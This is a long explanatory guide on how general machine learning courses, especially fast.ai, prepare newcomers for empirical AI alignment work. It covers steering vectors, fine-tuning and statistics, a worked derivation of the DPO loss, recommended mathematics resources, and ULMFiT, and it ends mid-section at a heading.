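# General machine learning courses as preparation for AI alignment research

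## What a language-model safety experiment requires

AI alignment research, also called safety research, studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when they do not. Much of it is machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from examples, so advisers often send newcomers to a general machine learning course first, such as fast.ai's, Andrej Karpathy's video lectures, one of Stanford University's, or a DeepLearning.AI specialization. The teachers of these courses mostly had other students in mind, such as people who want to classify photographs or build a product. How well a course prepares a future alignment researcher depends on the daily work of the research, which for most people in the field now means experiments on language models.

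### Language models and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections between the network's units, or neurons, arranged in layers. The training program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network, to work out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. Finally, it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new examples. As the network processes an input, it also produces intermediate numbers called activations, which differ with every input while the parameters stay the same. Some safety experiments change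 the parameters, and others work only with the activations.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right token, averaged over examples. The loss at a position is about 0.11 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 1.39 if it gave it 0.25.

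Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then works on each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, that goes through the whole model. The model predicts the next token from the final state of this vector.

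*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in training these models. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much of an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on chosen examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. According to the report, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so beginners do not pretrain models of that size. They start from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

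### The main kinds of alignment work

80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* places the field on a spectrum between empirical research, which involves experiments with current systems, and theoretical research, which involves mathematical reasoning about what would make future systems safe. Some empirical researchers work on interpretability, the study of why a model does what it does. Its mechanistic branch tries to identify the internal computations that produce the behaviour. Others build evaluations, which test a model's abilities or tendencies, including dangerous ones. Others run training experiments, in which they change how a model learns and measure the effect. For example, they might give the model human feedback, or deliberately train in a bad trait to study it. Theorists look for properties that a safe algorithm ought to have, and spend much of their time on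 proofs and formal frameworks.

These kinds of research overlap, since an interpretability result needs an evaluation to show that it matters. The number of people doing each kind varies a lot. The 2026 guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the share of full-time safety researchers who do empirical work above 80%. That is one person's estimate rather than a count, but 80,000 Hours also finds fewer openings in theory. Aspiring theorists would gain more from mathematics and theoretical computer science than from any of the general courses. Everyone else will need to run experiments, and three tasks small enough for a beginner cover most of the skills involved.

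### Steering a small model

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives newcomers an exercise in making a language model more cheerful without training it. The student has a commercial language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs them through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters. The student records the residual stream at a middle layer and subtracts the mean over the sad prompts from the mean over the happy ones to get a steering vector $v$. As the model generates text, the student adds the vector to the residual stream, replacing the activation $h$ with $h + c\,v$, where the coefficient $c$ sets the strength. A second language model rates how happy the outputs are.

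The method goes back to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which needed only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Averaging over 32 prompts on each side cancels some of the peculiarities of individual prompts. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the parameters unchanged and takes little computation. It does not always work, however, so measuring its effect matters as much as constructing the vector.

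Most of the difficulty is in handling tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that machine learning libraries use to store numbers. The recorded activations form an array of 32 prompts by some number of tokens by 768, the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Prompts differ in length, so the library pads the short ones with filler tokens, which the average has to leave out. It should also leave out the first token, whose activations are often abnormally large. Averaging along the wrong dimension, or over the padding, may well raise no error and produce a vector that has the right length but points in a useless direction.

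The student also needs access to the activations, which ordinary code for running a model does not expose. PyTorch, the most common library for neural networks, provides hooks, which are functions that run whenever a given layer runs and can read or change the data passing through it. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability work, makes hooks easier to use, and *How to be an AI safety research engineer* describes it as essential for that work.

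The student must then choose the experiment's settings, which determine whether the result is meaningful. Turner and colleagues tuned both the steering coefficient and the layer. When they steered GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 Small, towards the topic of weddings, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect peaked at layer 6, earlier than the middle layers that the paper elsewhere calls most effective. A student who tries only one layer and finds no effect has therefore learned little about whether steering works.

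The experiment also needs a baseline, because a happiness rating of 7 out of 10 is meaningless without the unsteered model's rating on the same prompts. Steering with a random vector of the same length is another useful comparison. If it raises the score by a similar amount, the increase isn't specific to the chosen direction. Steering can make text less fluent. When Turner and colleagues used it to make the OPT model less toxic, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. A high enough coefficient makes the text incoherent, and a judge model may still rate it as happy, so someone has to read the outputs.

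The exercise involves no training, so a student can complete it without having written a training loop if they are comfortable with arrays and know what a residual stream is.

### Fine-tuning a model and measuring the change

Here the student fine-tunes (trains further) an open-weight model of a few billion parameters on about 1,000 examples, then compares it with the original on held-out prompts, which were not used in training. The student should report the result with a confidence interval, a range that shows how much chance could have affected it. A safety version might train the model on flattering answers to questions about poetry and then test whether it has started to flatter people about their business plans. Researchers also work with datasets of this size. Some have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 outputs from stronger ones, according to *International AI Safety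 Report 2026*.

The student first prepares the data. Each family of chat models uses its own special markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and examples in the wrong format can degrade the model without any visible failure. The student normally computes the loss on the answer tokens alone, since the model should learn to answer and not to write the user's questions. In the training loop, the program runs a batch of examples through the model, computes the cross-entropy loss, backpropagates to get the gradients, updates the parameters, resets the gradients and repeats. The student picks a learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and watches the loss on a held-out set to see when the model begins to memorise its training examples.

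Memory limits the size of model a researcher can train. A model with 3 billion parameters takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ordinary training with the Adam optimizer stores each parameter's value, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, these take 48 gigabytes, not counting activations. Most beginners therefore use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

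The comparison asks for a little statistics. Suppose the original model flatters on 40% of 200 test prompts and the fine-tuned one on 50%. Treating the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.049,$$

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 0.3 to 19.7 percentage points. The effect might be tiny or very large. With 50 prompts the same ten-point difference would have an interval from about −9 to 29, and the experiment could not tell a change from no change. Because both models answer the same prompts, a paired analysis that looks at the change prompt by prompt is the better choice and often gives a narrower range. Neither calculation covers the randomness of training itself: a second run with a different random seed can produce a noticeably different model,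 and the only way to find out is to train again.

Engineers have tools for much of this. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations, for the testing half. It also recommends Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Researchers still have to choose the test prompts and judge whether the test measures flattery or only politeness.

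### Reading a training loss

The last task, which involves no code, is to find the equation for the loss in a paper and explain in plain words what each term does. The loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is a good example. The paper's method, DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then applied reinforcement learning, whereas DPO uses a single loss. That loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to a frozen reference copy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one.

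To get that sentence from the equation, a reader has to recognise a conditional probability, a logarithm of a ratio, an average over a dataset, the logistic function (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and a coefficient whose role the surrounding text explains. They must also remember that training changes only the probabilities from the model being trained, not those from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the objective as a simple binary cross-entropy, so anyone who has met logistic regression in an introductory course has seen its general form.

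GabeM's *ML Safety Research Advice* suggests sending a chatbot a screenshot of unfamiliar notation and asking for an explanation. That works well for looking up a symbol, but less well for judging whether the loss rewards what its designers wanted, which is usually what an alignment researcher needs to know. For instance, the DPO loss depends only on how likely the model makes the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so a model can lower the loss while making both answers less likely. A reader who can follow the terms will see that possibility and know to check for it in an experiment.

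### The skills side by side

The three tasks call for different mixtures of the same skills.

| Skill | Steering | Fine-tuning | Reading a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor handling | Average over prompts and tokens, skipping the padding | Batch examples of unequal length; restrict the loss to answers | Not needed |
| Loading and running a model | A small model on modest hardware | A few billion parameters, usually on a rented GPU | Not needed |
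| Access to activations | Read and change them at a chosen layer | Not needed | Not needed |
| Training loop | Not needed | The core of the task | Helps in picturing what the loss does |
| Baselines | Unsteered model; random vector | Original model on the same prompts | Not needed |
| Statistics | Spread of the ratings | Confidence interval; repeated runs | Averages over a dataset |
| Notation | Means and vector addition | Cross-entropy | The core of the task |

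*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* divides the skills an empirical researcher needs into engineering and general research ability, which includes designing experiments and noticing contradictions in the results. The upper rows of the table are engineering. Baselines and statistics belong to research ability, and someone fluent in PyTorch can still lack skill in both.

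### Who recommends which courses

In June 2025 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources. Its few general machine learning entries are Karpathy's Neural Networks: Zero to Hero, 3Blue1Brown's animated deep learning videos, Google's machine learning course, and the Deep Learning Curriculum by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. The list also includes two courses made for AI safety, ARENA's hands-on curriculum and BlueDot Impact's alignment course. It reflects what the organisation's advisers most often recommend, but 80,000 Hours did not measure which courses produced researchers.

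The longer 80,000 Hours career guide, written in about 2023 and still online in August 2026, suggests a wider range of resources for the basics of machine learning: 3Blue1Brown, the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, fast.ai, Full Stack Deep Learning, DeepLearning.AI's courses, and lectures from MIT, New York University and Google DeepMind. Hilton's curriculum appears further on, with a warning that it is probably very challenging. The newer list omits fast.ai and DeepLearning.AI and adds Karpathy. It is labelled noncomprehensive, so the omissions may mean little, but the changes fit a field that has moved to language models. Neither page's selection of machine learning courses includes Stanford's deep learning classes, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* or the Hugging Face courses.

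More recent advice tends to skip the general course. The 2026 roadmap recommends that newcomers start with BlueDot Impact and then go straight to ARENA, whose material many mentors assume their students know. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, which is undated, recommends ARENA and Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, as well as 3Blue1Brown for linear algebra. Karpathy is the only general teacher it recommends for language models.

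Programmes that mainly discuss ideas require much less background. *AI Safety Fundamentals*, the summer 2026 reading group run by MIT's student alignment organisation, MAIA, opens with self-paced material on neural networks, transformers and backpropagation. BlueDot Impact considers its own two-hour introduction to AI enough background for its *Technical AI Safety* programme. Two hours may be enough to follow a discussion of why reward signals go wrong, but it will not prepare anyone to solve the padding problem in the steering exercise.

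## The mathematics needed and where to learn it

Most empirical alignment research requires far less mathematics than a degree in the subject, though a newcomer who sees the one-line DPO loss in print might conclude otherwise. Thomas (2025), in *The maths you need to start understanding LLMs*, tells programmers new to AI that the vectors and matrices they met at school are enough to follow how a language model works, although inventing such models requires "serious maths". Running safety experiments requires a level of mathematics between these two.

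### What empirical researchers ask for

Nanda and Smith, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, put linear algebra first. They want newcomers to deeply understand basis, change of basis and matrices as linear maps, and they treat singular value decomposition, orthonormal matrices and eigenvectors as a bonus. The probability they list includes expected value, standard deviation, log likelihood and the central limit theorem. They ask for calculus only up to gradients, the chain rule and the intuition behind backpropagation.

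Career advice for empirical safety researchers in general gives a shorter list: basic probability, partial derivatives and the chain rule, matrix multiplication and inverses, eigenvectors, and maybe a couple of matrix decompositions. It leaves out basis and change of basis, which Nanda and Smith consider essential. The difference makes sense because interpretability researchers work with the vectors inside a model, while many other researchers can treat the model as a black box. Both lists omit KL divergence, which appears often in the literature on post-training, and confidence intervals, which researchers need whenever they compare two models.

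### Linear algebra

A basis is a set of vectors that combine to give every vector in a space in exactly one way. The vector (3, 1) is 3 steps along the first axis and 1 along the second. In the basis made of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same vector has coordinates 2 and 1, since 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). GPT-2 Small stores each residual stream vector as 768 numbers, which are its coordinates in whatever basis the program uses. A direction that corresponds to happiness will usually involve many of these coordinates, so a student who looks for a single "happiness coordinate" may well find nothing.

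Projection measures how much of one vector lies along another. The projection of an activation $h$ onto a direction $v$ is

$$\frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v,$$

where the dot product $h \cdot v$ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$ it gives (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to $v$. Researchers subtract the projection when they want to delete a direction from a model's activations and see whether the behaviour goes with it. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, rely on the same dot product. Nanda's 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, includes probes among the techniques that a beginner should be able to code unaided.

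A matrix is a linear map that takes in a vector and returns another, and multiplying two matrices chains their maps. Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, including in the attention formula, which Karpathy's course builds up in code. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The stretch factors are called singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is the matrix's rank.

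Matrix rank explains how LoRA works. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA with rank 16 builds the update from two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many. Because the update's rank is at most 16, it has at most 16 nonzero singular values. A student can run LoRA without knowing this, but if a fine-tuned model fails to learn a complicated behaviour, it helps to know that the rank limits how the weights can change.

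### Calculus

A partial derivative measures how fast an output changes when one input moves and the others stay fixed, and a gradient collects the partial derivatives into a vector. The chain rule multiplies the rates along a sequence of steps. For example, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$ and has the loss $(wx - y)^2$. With $w = 2$, $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, the error $wx - y$ is 1 and the loss is 1. The loss changes at a rate of twice the error, and the error changes at a rate of $x$ as $w$ changes, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves $w$ to 2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94, and the loss falls to about 0.67.

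PyTorch computes gradients automatically for models with billions of parameters, so empirical researchers seldom differentiate by hand. But they do need to know where gradients cannot flow. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning objective that DPO replaces is not differentiable, because choosing a token is a discrete step. A student who tries to backpropagate through generated text will run into the same problem.

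### Probability

An expectation is an average weighted by probability. In papers, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}$ means the average over examples from a dataset. When a model replaces $\mathcal{D}$ in the subscript, the average is over everything the model might generate, and researchers can only estimate it by sampling.

Language models work with logarithms of probabilities because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The logarithm of that probability is about −139, the sum of 200 terms of −0.693.

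KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If $p$ gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $q$ gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives about 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

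Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In the flattery example, 200 prompts gave an interval of roughly ten percentage points either way, and halving it would take 800. The standard error formula also breaks down for rare events, which matter a great deal in safety work. If a model does something dangerous in 0 of 200 tests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

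### The DPO loss, worked through

The loss that Rafailov and colleagues propose is easier to read in two pieces. The first is the log-ratio of an answer $y$, written here as $\rho(y)$, which compares its probability under the two models:

$$\rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The loss combines the log-ratios of the two answers in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

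The other symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer that people preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ the one they rejected (the loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model.
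- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the trained model should stay to the reference. The paper's default is 0.1.
- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is 0.5 for the preferred answer and −0.3 for the rejected one. The model is then about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and about 0.74 times as likely to give the rejected one.

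| Step | Result for this pair | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each answer's probability under the two models | 0.5 and −0.3 | Conditional probability; logarithm of a ratio |
| Subtract the rejected answer's log-ratio | 0.8 | Subtraction of logarithms |
| Multiply by β | 0.08 | Scaling |
| Apply the logistic function | 0.520 | Turning a score into a probability |
| Take the negative logarithm | 0.654 | Log likelihood, as in cross-entropy |
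| Average with the other pairs | One term of the mean | Expectation |

The 0.520 is the probability, according to the model's implied scores, that a person would prefer the winning answer. At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. A loss of 0.654 is therefore only a slight improvement. With β at 0.5, which the paper used for summarisation, the same pair would have a loss of about 0.513, so loss curves from runs with different values of β are not comparable.

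Log-ratios of −1.0 and −1.8 also differ by 0.8 and give the same loss of 0.654, although the preferred answer is only 37% as likely as under the reference model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that DPO lowers the probability of both answers in practice and that the exact consequences are not well understood.

Working out how training changes the model requires the chain rule. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(u))$, which is −0.48 here. Multiplying by β gives −0.048 for the log-probability of the preferred answer and +0.048 for the rejected one, so gradient descent raises the first and lowers the second. If the model ranked the pair wrongly, with a difference of −20, the magnitude would be 0.088. This weighting is important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising one probability and lowering the other without it, and on summarisation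 the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

The appendix to their paper is a good test of whether a reader can follow the gradient. The first line of the derivation swaps the preferred and rejected answers, and the final line gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which contradicts the main text. Lambert's derivation has the signs right. A student can check this with a calculator by raising the preferred log-ratio from 0.5 to 0.51 and recomputing the loss. It falls by about 0.00048, which matches the weight of 0.048 multiplied by the 0.01 increase.

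Following where the loss comes from is harder. The starting point is the reinforcement learning objective, which maximises the average reward $r(x, y)$ minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference. Writing the KL divergence out as an expectation and rearranging the logarithms turns the whole objective into a single KL divergence, and the best model is the one that makes it zero:

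$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference gives two answers equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best model chooses the better answer 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

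Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. Both answers share the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel and the DPO loss remains. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the finished loss has no KL term and that the penalty affects the loss only through the reference model. The derivation uses expectations, the rules for logarithms and the fact that KL divergence is never negative, but no calculus.

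### What the usual resources teach

3Blue1Brown's *Essence of Linear Algebra* takes about two hours, according to *Get Ready*, Université Paris-Saclay's reading list for students entering its AI master's program. The series' animations are probably the quickest way to see why a matrix is a map and why a change of basis doesn't change the vector. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* has chapters from 2017 on gradient descent and the calculus of backpropagation, and chapters from 2024 on transformers and attention. Someone who has only watched these videos can follow an explanation of steering but may not be able to compute a projection or notice that a tensor has the wrong shape.

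Nanda and Smith offer *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook by Sheldon Axler, as the alternative to the videos. It takes a very different approach, building the subject from abstract vector spaces and linear maps, and most of the exercises are proofs. A reader who finishes it will understand precisely what it means for a space to have no natural basis. The book is excellent preparation for theory, but it covers more than the steering task requires and doesn't teach how to handle arrays in Python.

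*Mathematics for Machine Learning*, a free textbook by Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, covers linear algebra, calculus and probability in one notation. It is the best choice here for someone who wants to read equations fluently and will do the exercises. Its applications are older methods such as linear regression and principal component analysis, so readers have to make the connection to language models themselves. The Coursera courses with the same name are gentler. Paris-Saclay lists the linear algebra and multivariate calculus courses at 19 hours each. They give more practice than videos, but neither is a probability course, and the DPO loss mostly uses probability.

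For gradients, *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) assumes only a first calculus course and, in 33 pages, works up to the gradient of one neuron with a squared-error loss. This extends the one-weight example above to many weights and many examples. Students will need another source for derivatives with respect to whole matrices, which a transformer layer requires. The paper's layout also differs from that of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which gives each derivative the shape of the variable it belongs to, as PyTorch does when it stores gradients. Results in one layout are the transpose (rows and columns swapped) of those in the other, so a student who mixes them will get shape errors or, with square matrices, wrong numbers. According to the textbook, readers may skip its matrix calculus section the first time through.

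None of these resources covers much statistics. Paris-Saclay recommends a 28-page crash course by Marina Wahl, with questions, which would be a reasonable start on the flattery comparison. For KL divergence and the DPO loss, Lambert's chapter works through the derivation line by line, including the algebra that papers leave out.

### Proofs and theoretical work

Theoretical alignment research needs a different kind of mathematics, because theorists want guarantees that hold in every case, while experimenters estimate what happens in some. In a standard first example from learning theory, a program chooses among 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that makes no mistakes on $n$ random examples. A rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time gets all $n$ right with probability below $0.95^n$. There are fewer than 1,000 such rules, so the chance that any of them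 gets all $n$ right is below $1000 \times 0.95^n$, which is under 5% at $n = 194$. With 194 examples, the chosen rule is therefore at least 95% accurate, with at least 95% confidence. The arithmetic is easy, and the skill is in seeing that these steps prove the claim.

One student took the University of Illinois's online course Mathematics of Machine Learning in summer 2023 to prepare for theoretical alignment work, and later published an account of it. The course had about 40 recorded lectures, homework, exams and two Python projects that each took an hour or two. Afterwards the student skimmed a paper on the convergence of reinforcement learning and recognised ideas from the course, such as the kind of guarantee just described. The student earned an A but found the material hard, decided that theory was a poor fit and turned to a hands-on curriculum. A classmate who developed language-processing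 software for a living dropped out because the material was too difficult.

The student worried most that people who struggle with a course like this will conclude that they are unsuited to alignment research. They would be wrong, because the course tests ability at proofs and most openings are for people who run experiments. This is a single account, but the advice to spend half an hour on an introduction to proof writing before paying for a course (this one cost at least $1,272) is easy to follow.

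### Learning it first or when a paper calls for it

Most practitioners advise starting on models before finishing the mathematics. Parr and Howard tell readers to learn to train networks first, because the mathematics makes more sense in context. For research, Nanda's 2025 guide similarly recommends learning the minimum, starting a project and going back when a gap appears. These are the opinions of experienced people, none of whom compared groups of students who learned in different orders.

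The advice works best when people can tell what they don't know. Someone who doesn't recognise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in a paper can look it up in an afternoon and will remember it better for having needed it. The same goes for singular value decomposition, matrix calculus and the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbots make this easier. Nanda suggests checking one's understanding by writing out an explanation, telling a chatbot that somebody else wrote it, and asking what that person missed, which makes flattery less likely.

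Expectation, sampling error and confidence intervals are worth learning before the first experiment, along with enough linear algebra to know what a direction in the residual stream is. Without the statistics, a researcher can mistake a difference that comes from too few prompts for a real finding, because no error message or unfamiliar symbol signals the problem. The rest of the mathematics can wait until a paper uses it.

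## fast.ai's Practical Deep Learning for Coders

Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas launched fast.ai in 2016 to spread an understanding of AI beyond a small elite. Its most popular course, Practical Deep Learning for Coders, is free. Howard organised the course around his advice, in a matrix calculus paper with Terence Parr, to train networks before studying the mathematics.

### The two parts and the book

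The current part 1 is a complete rewrite, announced in July 2022 in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022* (Howard, 2022). It has nine video lessons of about 90 minutes each. Students need a year of coding experience, preferably in Python, and high-school mathematics. Howard introduces calculus and linear algebra as they come up, and students train models on free cloud services. The videos follow chapters of a book, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, which students can read online for free as notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code).

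Most of the work is outside the videos. In *Lesson 1* of the 2019 edition, which had about as much video as the current part, Howard told students to expect 70 to 80 hours in all, including eight to ten hours of homework a week. Students who take the current part seriously will probably need about as much time.

Part 2 followed in April 2023 and is much harder. In *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion*, Howard (2023) recommends it to people who can already write a training loop from scratch. Over more than 30 hours of video, students rebuild Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. They must write each component in plain Python before using the PyTorch version, and they build their own small deep learning library, miniai. Wailes's course notes, *Fast.ai*, list 17 topics for part 2, one of which is attention and transformers.

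### From a bird classifier down to the loss

Howard teaches top-down, starting with a complete working model and explaining its parts later. Karpathy's course runs in the opposite direction.

In the opening example, students download photographs of birds and forests, sort them into two folders and fine-tune ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The fastai library handles most of this in three steps. The first describes the data, taking each label from the folder's name and holding back a random 20% of the photographs for validation. The second attaches the data to the pretrained network, and the third, a command called `fine_tune`, trains it. Given a photograph of a bird, the finished model assigns a probability of 1.0000 to "bird". It might well do the same for a photograph of a cooking pan, because "bird" and "forest"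 are its only possible answers.

The book later shows the steps inside `fine_tune`. *Comprehensive Image Classification Introduction @fastbook 05* (2022), a copy of the relevant chapter's code, includes these steps. The program first keeps the pretrained layers fixed and trains only the new final layers, for three epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.003. It then unfreezes the whole network and trains for 12 more epochs, at rates that rise from 0.000001 in the earliest layers to 0.0001 in the last. Early layers detect edges and colour gradients, which are useful for almost any photograph, so they should change very little. Later layers are more specific to the original task and need to change more.

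The course also teaches the components below that level. Lesson 3 covers gradient descent, matrix products and ReLU, a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero. In lesson 5 students write a neural network and its training loop. The book's chapter on classifying pet breeds covers cross-entropy, and a student's annotated copy, *Deep Learning For Coders with fastai & Pytorch* (2021), adds the calculation by hand. If the network gives three breeds scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first breed is correct, the loss is the negative logarithm of 0.67, or about 0.41. GPT-2 does the same calculation at every position in a text, with 50,257 possible tokens in place of the breeds.

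A student who gets this far understands fine-tuning fairly well. The main risk of teaching in this order is that a student who stops after lesson 2 has a model running on the web but little idea how it learned.

### ULMFiT and the language lesson

The course's approach to language grew out of Howard's own research. He devised a method called ULMFiT for an early fast.ai course and then wrote it up with Sebastian Ruder, at that time a PhD student. As Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, describe the field, researchers were still training most language-processing models from scratch for each new task, while people working on images routinely started from a pretrained network. ULMFiT brought the same economy to text in three stages:

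1. Pretrain a language model to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. The model was a three-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word after another, carries a running summary forward and has no attention.
2. Continue the same next-word training on text from the target task, such as film reviews. This stage needs no labels.
3. Add new output layers that classify a text, for example as a positive or negative review, and train on labelled examples.

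Careless fine-tuning erases what the model learned in pretraining. When Howard and Ruder trained all the classifier's layers at once on film reviews, its validation error was lowest after the first epoch and then rose. To prevent this, they set each layer's learning rate to that of the layer above divided by 2.6. They also raised the learning rate during the first tenth of training and lowered it slowly for the rest. In the third stage, they unfroze the layers one per epoch, starting from the last.

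Howard and Ruder then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On film reviews, the full method had a validation error of 5.00%. The error rose to 9.93% when they trained the classifier from scratch, 6.49% when they trained only the last layers, 6.87% when they trained everything at once, and 6.99% when they skipped the second stage. With only 100 labelled reviews, plus 50,000 unlabelled ones, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels. On a set of 500 test questions, its error was 3.6% against a previous best of 3.9%. They reported that this difference of one or two questions was not statistically significant.

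The first two stages look a lot like the way developers build chat models today.

| | ULMFiT | A current chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next-word prediction on Wikipedia | Next-token prediction on billions or trillions of examples |
| Second stage | Next-word prediction on text from the target task | Next-token prediction on example answers |
| Third stage | Training on labels, with new output layers | Reinforcement learning, or preference training such as DPO |
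| Output | One of a fixed set of labels | Text of any length |

A researcher who trains a model on 1,000 flattering answers is doing almost the same computation as ULMFiT's second stage, with the same risk of damaging the model's other abilities. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas ULMFiT changes them slowly and in turn. The third stages have little in common. ULMFiT ends with a classifier that can no longer generate text, so counting wrong labels is enough to evaluate it. It involves no human preferences, rewards, or open-ended answers that someone has to judge.

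The 2022 course keeps the idea but replaces the LSTM with a pretrained transformer. In *Lesson 4*, Howard uses Hugging Face's Transformers library to fine-tune DeBERTa v3 to rate how similar two phrases from patents are. The model's ratings soon reach a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings.

Howard explains that models of this kind learn by filling in words that the developers have deleted from a text. He also tells students that transformers "didn't really allow you to predict the next word of a sentence" because of how they are structured. That is true of DeBERTa but not of transformers in general. GPT-2 is a transformer whose attention steps use only earlier tokens, which lets it learn next-token prediction, and Howard shows the class some of its output at the end of the same lesson. Nearly all current safety work on language models uses the GPT kind. Nanda and Smith tell newcomers to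 interpretability that they can largely ignore the other designs, which include the one transformer that part 1 teaches in detail.

### The three sample tasks after fast.ai
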